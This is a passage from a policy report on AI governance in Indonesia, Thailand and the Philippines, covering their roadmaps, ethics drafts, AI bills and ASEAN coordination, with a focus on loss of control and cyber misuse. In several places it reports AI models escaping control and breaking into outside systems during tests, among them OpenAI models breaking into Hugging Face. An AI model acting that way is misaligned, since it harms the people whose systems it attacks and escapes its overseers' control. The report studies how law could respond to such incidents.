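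The law gives the state considerable inspection powers, at least on paper. Companies must hand over technical files, logs and training data during an inspection, and officials can order a suspension. But a provider need not disclose a high-risk system's parameters when explaining it to the authorities, though an outside tester might want to examine them, and the law sets up no public body to test advanced models. A ministry inspector could check in a few minutes whether a chat app identifies itself as a machine, but would probably have to rely on the developer or a testing institute abroad to learn whether the app could hack a power company.

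## Indonesia: an adoption roadmap and ethics rules

Indonesia's government has spent more than a year on a roadmap for spreading AI through government programmes and a set of ethics rules. Neither was in force at the start of December 2026. Both are less demanding than Vietnam's law, which was finished about two months after its October drafts.

### From the 2020 strategy to two presidential regulations

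Indonesia's national strategy, *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial Republik Indonesia 2020-2045* (2020), serves until 2045 as a reference for ministries, local governments and others working on AI. Its chapters cover ethics and policy, talent, infrastructure and data, industrial research, and priority fields. Apolitical's *Indonesia building a national AI roadmap through cross government consultation* says the strategy has struggled to keep pace with generative AI.

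In 2025 the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs set up a task force with seven working groups, according to the digital rights organisation EngageMedia (2025). The task force produced a white paper of about 179 pages, which the ministry planned to turn into two presidential regulations. Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, a director general at the ministry, said in VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* that the roadmap would foster innovation and the ethics regulation would be about sustainability and community.

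The government missed its first target of 2025 and moved the launch to early 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move* (2025). Juwita's *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (2026) reported that the ministry had sent both drafts to the State Secretariat by late June 2026. Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026) reported that the roadmap was waiting for President Prabowo Subianto's signature. But on 31 October, Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026) described the government as still drafting both documents.

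Prabowo appears to have signed neither the roadmap nor the ethics rules by 2 December 2026, so both are best treated as drafts. The roadmap is supposed to cover 2026 to 2029, so nearly a quarter of that period has passed without it.

### AI in school meals and health checks

The roadmap tells ministries and regional governments how to adopt AI, especially in the president's priority programmes. The most prominent of these is a $15 billion free-meals scheme. According to Reuters, the draft would have AI design menus for each region, monitor kitchen hygiene, forecast demand, detect irregularities and combine health data to warn of emergencies early. The scheme has had problems in several of these areas. Tens of thousands of children suffered food poisoning in 2025, and the authorities dismissed and arrested the head of the programme in June 2026.

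Other planned uses include predicting food prices, screening for tuberculosis and detecting hoaxes, according to Fitrianggraeni and Putri of the law firm Anggraeni and Partners. The draft also provides for a "sovereign AI fund", which the state wealth fund Danantara would mainly run. The government expects AI to add as much as 12%, or $366 billion, to GDP by 2030.

If the software overlooks a dirty kitchen, children may fall ill. That is an ordinary product failure, which inspectors can catch if they keep visiting. The risk would be closer to one from advanced AI if kitchens and clinics across the country depended on one general-purpose model and it failed everywhere at once. The model would probably be foreign, since analysts told Reuters that Indonesia lacks the chips and skills to be an AI developer. Reuters' account of the draft mentions no requirement for a fallback.

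Ministries are already using AI on a large scale without waiting for the signature. In *Indonesia's largest AI experiment barely has safety net*, Halim (2026) criticised the head of the National Economic Council for presenting the AI "cleaning" of 270 million people's personal data across eight ministries as a triumph.

### What the texts contain on risk

The white paper's summary in the OECD's policy database, *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), lists algorithmic bias, privacy violations, data security and the misuse of AI. Indonesia's national contact point supplied the summary. The ethics draft goes into more detail. Mondaq, a legal analysis site, has an article-by-article account of the version dated 27 January 2026, and MT Advisory's *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026) covers the draft's safeguards.

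| Text | General-purpose models | Loss of control | Biological or cyber misuse | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, per its OECD summary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Misuse of AI" in general | A principle for the whole life of a system |
| Roadmap draft, per Reuters and Fitrianggraeni and Putri | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Human-centered AI" as an aim |
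| Ethics draft, per Mondaq and MT Advisory | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Avoidance of harm and misuse" | "Governance and human control" as a minimum safeguard |

These absences are not conclusive, because summaries can leave things out. But both accounts of the ethics draft are written to tell companies what they will have to do, so they are unlikely to have omitted a set of duties for general-purpose models.

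The ethics draft has three tiers of risk. The top tier, "unacceptable", covers uses that threaten users' safety and human rights, such as social scoring, or real-time facial recognition in public without a legal basis. AI is high-risk if it uses sensitive personal data or may significantly affect areas such as safety, health, employment and essential public services. Low-risk AI, such as a chatbot that gives a government office's opening hours, poses little or no threat.

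An official could put a frontier model in the high-risk tier because of its possible effect on safety. But the chatbot that gives opening hours might run on the same model, and the draft's examples classify that chatbot by what it does for the public, without considering how the model could help a hacker.

The draft would apply to developers, who according to MT Advisory's list include anyone who designs, trains or substantially modifies a model. That is a wider group than Singapore's guide to agents addresses. Developers would have to assess their own systems for bias, accountability, privacy and social risks. In a separate summary of a 2025 version, Fitrianggraeni and Putri also mention stress testing. Neither account of the January version mentions it, so it is unclear whether that requirement was kept.

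### A complaint that nobody could file

The ministry is also working on rules for reporting AI incidents under the planned ethics regulation. In September 2026, a group of civil society organisations published some of the draft articles with its proposed changes (Ramzy M. (2026), in *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA*). In the ministry's wording, a user, defined as someone who uses the AI system directly, may complain to a director general or to the system's operator and must supply evidence.

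Suppose a developer's model broke into an Indonesian bank's computer systems during a test. The bank was not using the model, so it would not count as a user and could not complain under this wording. It might not know that an AI system was responsible. The articles that the group quotes do not require the developer to disclose the break-in.

The civil society version would solve much of this problem. Anyone affected by an AI system could file a report, and companies would have to report serious incidents within three days of learning about them, without waiting for a complaint. Serious incidents would include deaths and widespread disruption of vital infrastructure. Companies inside and outside Indonesia would have to keep records for five years, including the version of the model involved. The proposal focuses mainly on human rights, with examples such as leaked pupils' data and water shortages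 near data centres, but its reporting rule would also suit accidents involving frontier AI quite well.

Article 10 of the ethics draft exempts sensitive defence and security matters from monitoring, along with non-commercial testing, development and research. A company testing an unreleased model might try to claim the testing exemption. The exemption applies only to lawful activity, so a test that ended with a break-in would probably lose it, but by then monitoring could no longer prevent the harm.

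### Officials have begun to talk about autonomous AI

Indonesian officials have been more specific about advanced AI in public than the drafts are. *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* (Kurniawan, 2026) reported that in August 2026, a week after Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, officials said the coming rules would focus on increasingly autonomous systems and require human oversight. In October, Nezar Patria, a deputy minister of communication and digital affairs, warned that an error by an AI agent authorized to act in a bank could have fatal consequences and even cause systemic economic chaos, according to Antara News.

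In November the ministry was preparing rules on attacks by AI agents and working with BSSN, the national cyber agency, according to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026). Of all the Indonesian plans, this one comes closest to a policy on large-scale misuse. Five days later Prabowo called for "real and effective" human control of AI (Putra, *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia*, 2026).

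These statements strongly suggest that the government is aware of the danger. But the January draft predates them, and its "human control" safeguard is too general to guide a bank in containing an agent or a developer in containing a model.

New rules on cyberattacks may also achieve little if nobody applies them. Lebang (2026), in *Indonesia's cybersecurity needs more than a law*, argues that existing instruments have gone unused, so BSSN's problem is not simply a lack of authority. Indonesia first tried to pass a cybersecurity law in 2019, and the current bill reached the House of Representatives only in March 2026.

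### Whether a five-year plan can keep up

Patria has given the government's clearest answer to the problem of unexpected capabilities. In September he said that nobody had imagined generative AI would become so powerful or have so many unforeseen consequences, "even for its own developers" (Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026)). A ten-year policy might therefore be too slow to change. The government chose a five-year plan so that it could evaluate and adjust its policies as the technology developed.

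A five-year plan is better than a ten-year one, and far better than the 25-year strategy of 2020. But even a shorter plan stays fixed until it expires unless someone has the job of revising it. AI's hacking ability jumped within 2026, and a government that waited for the next roadmap would respond about three years late.

The roadmap draft provides for review. Under Article 9, a National AI Coordination Task Force led by the minister would monitor, evaluate and synchronise its implementation. The OECD's summary of the white paper also lists measurable indicators and periodic evaluation "to keep the roadmap relevant".

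This supports part of Patria's argument, since the task force could tell the government that the plan had become outdated. But its main task, as Fitrianggraeni and Putri describe it, is to track implementation and prevent institutions' rules from overlapping. It might count the clinics that use AI to screen for tuberculosis and never ask what the newest models can do. Their summary mentions no date for revising the roadmap and no event, such as a serious accident or a jump in hacking ability, that would require a revision. Vietnam's law does better here, because it sets both a deadline and a trigger for reviewing the national strategy. (Fitrianggraeni and Putri do write of continuous policy renewal under the ethics regulation, but their reference for it is a philosophy journal, not the draft.)

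On 2 December 2026, Deputy Minister Patria proposed reviewing a 2024 presidential regulation on publishers' rights to make it relevant again after changes in technology (Santosa (2026), in *Wamenkomdigi Usulkan 4 Langkah Strategis Jaga Keberlanjutan Media di Era AI*). The regulation needed updating after about two years. It is encouraging that a deputy minister raised the problem, but frontier AI needs a more dependable way to keep rules current than relying on an official to notice.

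### Decree or statute

The government's case for regulating by presidential decree rests partly on expertise. Meutya Hafid, the minister, said in June that the ministry was "not in a position to regulate the entire sector" and would provide a broad umbrella under which each sector could write its own rules (Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026)). According to Budiman's January 2026 briefing for the House, *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia*, the roadmap is meant to make existing laws on electronic transactions, data protection and copyright work together, not to replace them.

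The president can also sign or amend a decree without a parliamentary vote, which should be a large advantage with a technology that changes every few months. So far it has not made Indonesia faster. Vietnam's parliament passed a whole AI law while Indonesia's two decrees were going through the executive.

Another weakness of presidential regulations is that, unlike laws, they cannot carry penalties, as The Jakarta Post reported in October 2025. A year later, the newspaper's editorial board called executive orders and administrative decrees "fundamentally insufficient" on their own for such a consequential technology (*Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026)).

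Some legislators agree. On 17 November 2026 the House commission responsible for digital affairs proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme (Putra, 2026, *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*). The commission's deputy chair, Dave Laksono, argued that Indonesia was falling behind neighbours such as Malaysia and Singapore, which already had detailed legal frameworks. Singapore is a poor example because its AI frameworks are voluntary. The head of the legislation committee said the bill could join the short-term list only if a supporting academic paper was ready, and would otherwise go on the medium-term list. The commission is also still working on bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting.

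Companies want narrower rules. In February, BSA (2026), a software industry association, objected to the ethics draft's definition of AI, its risk categories and its incident reporting. In March it asked for a public consultation and a focus on high-risk uses. A member of the government's task force who wrote parts of the roadmap draft said that Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to it. These companies have an interest in light rules, but there is no sign that Indonesia, unlike Vietnam, ever drafted duties for general-purpose models, so the companies may have had no such duties to oppose.

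Domestic critics have not asked for such duties either. *Indonesia AI's strategy* (Bangsa, 2026) calls for a stronger safety net for vulnerable workers, and the civil society groups concentrate on human rights. A statute from this debate would probably penalize social scoring and misuse of personal data, which would be worthwhile, but it would still leave out loss of control. Prabowo could add loss of control to the ethics regulation without a statute and make a body responsible for it. The choice between a decree and a statute affects enforcement, but it does not explain why the drafts do not mention frontier models.

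### Indonesia's answers to the four questions

On the first question, no Indonesian text appears to name loss of control. The ethics draft requires human control as a general safeguard, not as a response to systems that act against their operators' wishes. The texts mention misuse in general terms, but not biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The planned rules on attacks by AI agents could change that for cyberattacks.

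The Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs is in charge of AI policy, and BSSN deals with cyberattacks. The coordination task force would oversee the roadmap, and the ministry could set up a National AI Ethics Forum to help coordinate the ethics rules. None of these bodies is responsible for addressing loss of control over AI.

The draft ethics regulation imposes no duties because Prabowo has not signed it. If he signed it this month, ministries and companies would have two years, until December 2028, to prepare. MT Advisory finds no express sanctions in the draft, although companies could still face penalties under older laws on data protection, copyright and electronic transactions.

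The state has little ability to check whether companies comply. The ethics draft relies on companies' self-assessments and on complaints, and it leaves the technical details of a planned monitoring system for later. Even the supervisory authority for the 2022 data protection law was still waiting for its own presidential regulation in 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates*.

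Indonesia does have one blunt tool, blocking access to AI services. In January 2026 the ministry temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok because people were using it to make and distribute pornography. Officials could also block a model that helped criminals attack a power station, if they found out in time, but blocking would not stop a model already inside an Indonesian network.

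## Thailand and the Philippines: national strategies and AI bills

Thailand and the Philippines have each spent years on AI legislation, but neither appears to have had an AI law at the start of December 2026. Thailand has settled on a single draft, which would give the government several powers it could use on frontier models. The Philippines has a roadmap from its trade department, a strategy from its science department and competing bills, and nobody is clearly in charge.

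### Thailand's plan for 2022–2027

Thailand's National AI Strategy and Action Plan, which the cabinet approved in July 2022, covers ethics and regulation, infrastructure, skills, research, and the use of AI by business and government. It does not mention loss of control, but it predates ChatGPT, so the omission is weak evidence of what officials think now.

The government's actions under the plan since then are better evidence. On 28 August 2026 the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society launched the TH-AI Passport, which gives citizens access to more than 30 commercial models from over 14 developers, along with lessons in using them. According to Xinhua's *Thailand launches state-backed AI access scheme after 1.3 mln sign-ups* (2026), the ministry hopes to reach up to 5 million people. In early 2026, 12.4% of working-age Thais used generative AI, compared with 17.8% worldwide and 63.4%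 in Singapore. The minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, called preparing the population for AI a key mission under the plan. Chaichanok expects countries to compete more on how well their people use the technology than on having the most advanced technology.

This growth policy is reasonable for a country so far behind Singapore, but it also makes the ministry a distributor of general-purpose models. If one of the 30 models proved good at breaking into networks, the ministry would have to decide whether to keep offering it to millions of people. Xinhua's account describes user training but mentions no safety tests of the models.

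The bodies above the ministry have similar priorities. Tech for Good Institute's *Governance Meets Reality* reports that the National AI Committee, formed in 2025 under the Prime Minister, is meant to make Thailand the region's AI hub by 2027. The plan also expires that year, and its successor would be an obvious place to assign someone to follow frontier models, without requiring a vote in parliament.

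### From two drafts to one set of principles

Thailand's first attempts at AI legislation were two separate drafts. In 2022, the office that supports the national digital economy committee drafted a royal decree on businesses that use AI, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), part of the digital ministry, followed in 2023 with a draft act to promote AI innovation. Both drafts sorted AI into prohibited, high-risk and general uses, according to a 2025 news report carried by Magzter.

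ETDA later decided to merge the drafts and put a set of principles out for consultation in May and June 2025. It explained that the earlier drafts had followed the EU's model and needed to fit Thai conditions better. An official quoted in The Phuket News said the government did not want the law "to set up a barrier" and hoped it would draw Thais into AI.

The principles left each sector's regulator to list prohibited and high-risk systems. ETDA's AI Governance Center would coordinate the regulators and cover systems that no sector's regulator covered. A provider of high-risk AI would have had to manage its risks by a recognised standard and report serious incidents, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025). A foreign provider would also have needed a representative in Thailand. Ignoring the standard would not have been an offence in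 itself, but it could have made the provider liable if somebody was hurt.

The principles came closest to addressing loss of control in their treatment of unpredictable AI. They would attribute every action by an AI system to a human, and in Tilleke & Gibbins' summary, developers and users "cannot escape liability by citing unpredictability alone". A second principle dealt with contracts. For example, a hotel whose AI purchasing agent ordered 10,000 chairs instead of ten would not have to pay for them if it could not reasonably have foreseen the mistake and the seller knew, or could have known, that something was wrong.

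Both rules are sensible, and the first would matter a great deal if a model escaped from its developer, because the developer would argue that nobody could have predicted it. But the rules only determine who pays for the harm, and neither would require a company to check beforehand whether it could stop its model.

### The draft act of July 2026

ETDA published a full draft act in July 2026. Tilleke & Gibbins (*Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026) date the release to 2 July, while Baker McKenzie (2026) gives 9 July, which is probably when the formal consultation opened. The consultation closed on 14 August.

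The draft bans AI that manipulates people through subliminal techniques or causes widespread unfair discrimination. High-risk systems are those that a royal decree designates because they affect national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities. A royal decree may also require certain systems to be licensed, or at least registered, before anyone deploys them. Makers of AI that generates images, audio or video would have to assess and reduce its risks, and mark its output so that software can recognise it.

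None of the law firms that summarised the draft mentions a section on general-purpose models. An earlier version had no explicit provisions on them, according to Kosada Law, a small legal site, which added that this could change. The most detailed public commentary on the July draft comes from BSA (2026), the software industry association that also objected to Indonesia's ethics draft. BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objects to about a dozen sections by number but mentions general-purpose and open-weight models only in its own argument about liability. It would surely have commented on a chapter of duties for such models if the draft had one.

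So the draft most likely relies on general wording, as Vietnam's law does. The question is how far that wording would stretch.

### How far the Thai draft could stretch

Providers of high-risk AI would have to keep their systems "subject to meaningful human control". This phrase comes closest in the draft to addressing loss of control, and it is stronger than Indonesia's "governance and human control" because it would be a legal duty. A developer whose model did not follow its operators' instructions would be in breach. The regulator could also publish guidelines on 13 areas, including cybersecurity and human oversight, and could use them to ask for tests of models' hacking ability.

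All this depends on a royal decree designating the system as high-risk. According to BSA's account of Section 35, a system can be designated only if a supervising agency considers it necessary, so in practice each regulator would propose systems from its own sector. The energy regulator might propose software that balances the power grid. It would be much less likely to propose a chatbot that a criminal could use to attack the grid, because nobody deploys the chatbot in the energy sector.

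The term "national security" offers a way round this. The wording seems to let a security agency argue that a model able to break into hardened company networks affects national security wherever people use it, though an agency would have to be willing to make that argument.

The power to require a licence is potentially stronger. The government could decree that any model above a certain level of hacking or biological ability needs a licence before anyone offers it in Thailand. This would come close to the extra oversight above a threshold that Singapore's frameworks suggest, but it would be binding. Section 33 also lets a national committee add to the list of prohibited risks by announcement, and BSA points out that the draft gives no criteria for doing so. The committee could add AI systems that their operators cannot reliably stop. However, a ban worded that way would be hard to apply,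 because a developer will nearly always believe it can stop its model until it tries and fails.

The draft's geographical reach appears well suited to frontier models because it covers any action that affects people in Thailand, even one taken abroad. If a model being tested in California broke into a Bangkok bank's computer systems, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the break-in would clearly affect people in Thailand.

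The draft also exempts research and development carried out before a system is distributed or offered as a service. OpenAI's models were unreleased when they broke into Hugging Face, so a similar test would probably be exempt. A Thai judge might decide that breaking into another company's systems is not research. But going by Tilleke & Gibbins's summary of the draft, the developer could reasonably argue that the exemption covers the whole test, including the part that went wrong. Vietnam's drafters removed a similar exemption that was in their October 2025 text. Thailand's drafters could do the same, or at least withdraw the exemption when a test affects outsiders.

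The exemption also weakens the draft's liability rule, which should otherwise deter careless developers. Section 62 makes companies jointly liable for damage regardless of intention or negligence. By BSA's reading, it applies only to damage from violations of the act. A developer that was exempt, or whose model no decree had designated, might not have violated the act at all. The bank would then have to prove fault under ordinary civil law, against a company on another continent.

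The committee could also designate suppliers of AI to government agencies and critical infrastructure, and dictate contract terms on security, risk management, modification and termination. A Thai electricity company, for example, could then have a contractual right to hear from its model supplier about a serious security failure. Such a term could bind a foreign developer even if nobody had designated its model as high-risk. However, it would protect only customers, and attackers could target others.

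### Weak penalties and a slow way to stop a system

Administrative fines run from 1 million to 5 million baht, roughly $30,000 to $150,000. These would be significant for a Thai start-up but trivial for a frontier developer, which would care far more about losing access to the Thai market.

Under Thailand's draft bill, the regulator may order a company to correct its safeguards. To suspend a service or recall a product, it needs the minister's approval and then a court order. If the company refuses to comply, the regulator must return to court to have internet providers block it. The 2025 principles would have let regulators issue the first of these orders themselves. Judicial control is a good protection against officials who would suspend a service merely because they dislike it, and Thai companies have good reason to want it. But the process is poorly suited to an AI-run cyberattack, which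 could be over before the minister approves an order. An emergency power that expired after, say, 72 hours unless a judge confirmed it would meet both concerns.

### What BSA would take out

BSA wants the government to delete the prohibited tier, or else limit it to a closed list. It wants high-risk status to depend on specific uses, such as decisions about jobs, credit, healthcare or housing. It also asks the government to remove the contract controls, the requirement to process some data in Thailand, and strict liability.

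Much of this criticism is fair. Companies should be able to tell what a law prohibits, and a power to ban anything by announcement could do a lot of damage if misused. But BSA objects to nearly every provision that could be extended to frontier models. If high-risk status depended only on use, a model's ability to attack a power station would never count, because no customer would declare that use.

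BSA argues that AI risks are "inherently use-case specific". That is true of loan software, but a model that can exploit weaknesses in a network has that ability regardless of why the customer bought it.

The association also wants cybersecurity tools, including those that look for vulnerabilities, to count as low-risk unless there is evidence otherwise. Defenders need such tools, and burdening them with paperwork would help attackers. But a tool that finds weaknesses for a hospital's security team can also find them for a thief, so a presumption based on the buyer's purpose would exempt some of the most capable systems.

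BSA concedes that developers should be responsible for what they control, including how they design and test a model and communicate its capabilities and limitations. A drafter could turn that concession almost directly into a duty on frontier developers to test for dangerous abilities and share the results.

### Where the Thai bill stood in late 2026

By the end of November 2026 the draft had probably not reached the cabinet. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand’s Proposed AI Law* (2026), ETDA first reviews the comments, consults other agencies and revises the text. The ministry then asks the cabinet to approve it in principle before it goes to parliament. On 20 October the cabinet reviewed 39 bills that it had already approved. Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) names only some of them, and none of those is an AI bill. A month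 later Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) still described ETDA as pushing for the country's first AI law.

In July, Rajah & Tann Asia reported a general expectation that the law would take six to 24 months to come into force. The early end of that range, January 2027, now looks impossible. The rules on risk and serious incidents would start only 180 days after publication. Tun-atiruj (2026) notes in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach* that many of the main obligations await later decrees and guidance, so the rules might have little to apply to even then. Rajah & Tann Asia also found that the draft does not clearly name a single regulator, while Digital Policy Alert reports that it would give the governing role to an existing national committee.

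### What the AI Governance Practice Center does

For now, ETDA's AI Governance Practice Center does most of the practical work on AI governance in Thailand. It is either the successor to the centre that the 2025 principles would have put in charge or the same centre under a new name. According to Post Today, it writes guidelines and tools, monitors AI risks and laws, trains people in government and business, and advises organisations that want to set up their own controls.

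Its tools are for self-assessment. The AI Readiness Scan, for example, lets an organisation judge how prepared it is to use AI. ETDA's framework asks the organisation to set up an internal structure for governing AI, plan how it will respond to risks, and oversee each system from data input to data disposal at the end of the service. A hospital that did all this would know who approves a new diagnostic program and what happens to patients' records, but it would learn nothing about the abilities of the model behind its chatbot, because the scan assesses the hospital rather than the model.

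The centre's AI Governance Week in the summer of 2026 drew more than 1,000 visitors and 24,000 online viewers, according to a July 2026 press release on ThaiPR.NET. Safety and system testing were among the topics. ETDA is also planning a sandbox where companies can try out governance methods. These are good foundations for a testing body, and the centre is already responsible for monitoring risks. But the published descriptions of its work include no tests like Singapore's trials of computer-use agents, let alone Britain's simulated company network.

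The Thai newspaper Post Today says AI governance is becoming more important, partly because an OpenAI agent escaped control and carried out cyberattacks. The newspaper, not ETDA, recommends emergency stops for technology companies' systems.

### Two Philippine strategies

The Philippines has divided its AI planning between two departments. The Department of Trade and Industry published its first AI roadmap in 2021, with chapters on infrastructure, research, the workforce and regulation. In July 2024 it launched version 2.0, updated to account for generative AI, and a Center for AI Research meant to help Philippine businesses use the technology. The Department of Science and Technology has its own national AI strategy and has planned to spend about 2.6 billion pesos on AI projects up to 2028.

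A trade department will naturally focus on how AI can help firms, and a science department on which research to fund. Neither has an obvious reason to consider what happens if a foreign model attacks a Philippine port. The profile by Chua and colleagues records nothing on loss of control in the national strategy.

The split also makes it hard to say who would take on a new risk. *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, 2026) describes the government's efforts as scattered across agencies with overlapping mandates. Overlap can be harmless when several agencies want the same task, but loss of control over AI is expensive to study and may never produce a visible success, so each agency could assume that another is responsible for it.

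The president could fix that part of the problem without Congress, because an executive order can give an agency a task, though it cannot create new crimes or penalties. In April 2024, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. issued Executive Order 58 to adopt the National Cybersecurity Plan 2023–2028, which the Department of Information and Communications Technology carries out. A similar order could tell that department to follow what AI testers abroad find about new models and to warn hospitals and power companies. It would cost very little, and because the Philippines has chaired ASEAN this year, other member states would have noticed it.

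### Bills about rights

Philippine legislators have concentrated on people's rights. House Bills 2827 and 3195 set out five fundamental rights for every Filipino in dealings with AI (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026, *From principles to practice*). A similar earlier bill, House Bill 7913 of 2023, also listed five: protection from "unsafe and ineffective" systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, the right to know when AI is in use, and the right to a remedy.

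Only the right to protection from unsafe systems could extend to advanced AI. A model that breaks into a hospital's computers is unsafe in the ordinary sense, and a patient whose operation was cancelled as a result could claim a violation of this right. But the drafters paired "unsafe" with "ineffective", which suggests they had in mind a product that works badly for the person it is used on, such as a diagnostic program that misses tumours, rather than a frontier model that does harm by working well, as in a cyberattack.

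The effect of these rights also depends on whom they bind. If they bind only companies that use AI on Filipinos, the patient has a claim against the hospital, which was itself a victim. If they also bind developers, the patient has to show that a foreign company's model was unsafe without access to the model or its test results. A bill of rights could address this by requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and publish the results. Without such a duty, the right to safety would mostly help people after an accident, and only if they could work out what caused it.

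Senator Pia Cayetano's Senate Bill 25, filed in 2025, would create a National AI Commission to oversee the technology. A single commission is a good answer to the complaint that oversight is scattered across agencies. If Congress included loss of control over AI in its mandate, the commission would be the first body in the Philippines clearly responsible for that risk. Otherwise, it would probably spend its early years on the many complaints it will receive about hiring software and deepfakes.

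The Philippines has a separate debate about deepfakes and false information. Eco-Business' *Philippine anti-online disinformation bill feared to threaten freedom of speech* reports that media advocates want Congress to stop prioritizing a disinformation bill and write a comprehensive framework for AI instead. They ask for safeguards on transparency, privacy, discrimination, jobs and the environment. So critics of the current bills, like those in Indonesia, want broader protection from present harms and are not pressing for rules on frontier models.

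### A cybersecurity bill that may matter more

The bill most useful against large-scale misuse may be the one to create a National Cybersecurity Agency, though it isn't about AI. The House of Representatives approved it on third and final reading in August 2026, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House approves bill creating National Cybersecurity Agency* (2026). It would set security requirements for government institutions and operators of critical information infrastructure. It is further along than the two rights bills, which Ferrer and Tupaz still described as filed two days earlier. The Senate has to agree before the president can sign it, and any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in mid-2028 will lapse.

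Strong computer security helps protect a power company from both a criminal using a chatbot and an AI model that has escaped from a test, and its engineers do not need to know which is attacking. The bill is therefore a better defence against an escaped model than most AI bills in the region, although it presumably does not mention that risk.

The cybersecurity law would only be a defence, because its requirements fall on possible victims and it gives developers no new duties. It also would not help with a model that gives a terrorist good advice on growing a pathogen. The agency would need staff who understand how quickly AI attackers are improving, because an operator could meet requirements based on how human hackers behaved in 2023 and still be vulnerable.

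### Whether an importer should copy the EU

The Philippine commentator Ferrer (2026) argues in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* that Congress would be wrong to legislate for frontier AI at all. Ferrer says legislators are "copying the wrong homework" by using the EU's AI Act as a model, because it suits places that develop frontier AI and the Philippines mostly uses it. Ferrer says the deployment of AI is already causing harm there through job losses in call centres and back offices and through deepfakes, such as a video of fake student interviews about the vice-president's impeachment, which a senator shared and then defended.

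Philippine legislators have good reason to start with jobs. Outsourcing employed 1.57 million Filipinos in 2023 and produced 7.4% of GDP, and Ferrer cites an estimate that 89% of the industry's jobs face a high risk of automation.

Ferrer is also right that Manila cannot supervise how a company in San Francisco trains a model. But most of the EU's act, and most of what other countries have borrowed from it, concerns uses of AI such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and identifying faces. Copying the act would mainly give the Philippines more rules for the uses that worry Ferrer. The act's duties for the most powerful models are in a separate part, which Vietnam's drafters copied and then removed. Congress could adopt either part without the other.

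Ferrer's June 2026 claim that harm arrives through deployment became less convincing a month later, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been deployed. The Philippines may also be a more attractive target than most AI importers, because its outsourcing companies handle the accounts and records of customers all over the world.

The law of a country that imports AI should therefore differ from the EU's, but it should still cover frontier models. A short requirement to report security breaches that affect people in the Philippines would be more useful than a copy of the EU's rules on training.

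### How the two countries answer the four questions

Thailand's draft act does not appear to name loss of control, though it comes close by requiring "meaningful human control" of systems that a decree designates as high-risk. Cybersecurity is one of the subjects that guidelines may cover, and the published summaries do not mention biological misuse. ETDA's centre monitors AI risks in general but is not specifically responsible for loss of control. The draft is not yet law, so it imposes no duties. If parliament passed it unchanged, a frontier developer would have to manage the risks of any model that generates images, audio or video, but the duty of human control would apply only after a further decree, and internal tests would probably remain exempt. Officials could demand corrections, but they have no public body that tests advanced models, so they would have to rely on test results from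 others.

The Philippines does worse on most of these points. The debate over its AI bills has been about rights, jobs and deepfakes, and does not seem to include loss of control. The government has a plan and a department for cyberattacks, so large-scale misuse is at least partly covered, but no agency is clearly responsible for loss of control. The AI bills impose no duties until Congress passes one, and the cybersecurity bill, if the Senate agrees to it, would bind infrastructure operators but not AI developers. A new agency could inspect a power company's defences but would have no evident means of inspecting an AI model involved in an attack on them.

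The main difference is that Thailand has less left to do. Its draft already includes a licensing power, applies beyond the country's borders and provides a way to block a service, so the government could cover frontier models by deleting one exemption and issuing one decree. The Philippine Congress would first have to choose among several bills and decide which agency is in charge.

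## How ASEAN coordination shapes national policy

All five governments belong to ASEAN, and a common ASEAN policy on AI could save the weaker administrations a lot of work. Indonesia and the Philippines could adapt a text that eleven countries had already accepted instead of writing their own rules for frontier models. Since 2024 ASEAN has produced two guides, a roadmap, a digital masterplan and a declaration on AI safety. None of these legally binds governments or companies, so they can influence national policy only by persuading officials or giving them text to copy.

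### How an ASEAN text comes about

ASEAN has no parliament that can pass laws for its members. Its charter makes consultation and consensus the basis for decisions, which in practice means a text goes ahead once no government objects. The charter also commits members not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. A government that dislikes a proposed rule can therefore get it softened before it is adopted, and can expect little public criticism from its neighbours if it later ignores the rule.

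The ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe) went through the usual stages. Malaysia proposed it, and ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok in January 2025. Malaysia's digital ministry then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (MyDIGITAL, 2025), an announcement from the agency that hosted the work. In August, ASEAN's secretary-general described the network's declaration as still in development (Kao, *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, 2025). National leaders adopted the declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 and left the practical arrangements to the digital ministers, who met again in Hanoi in January 2026.

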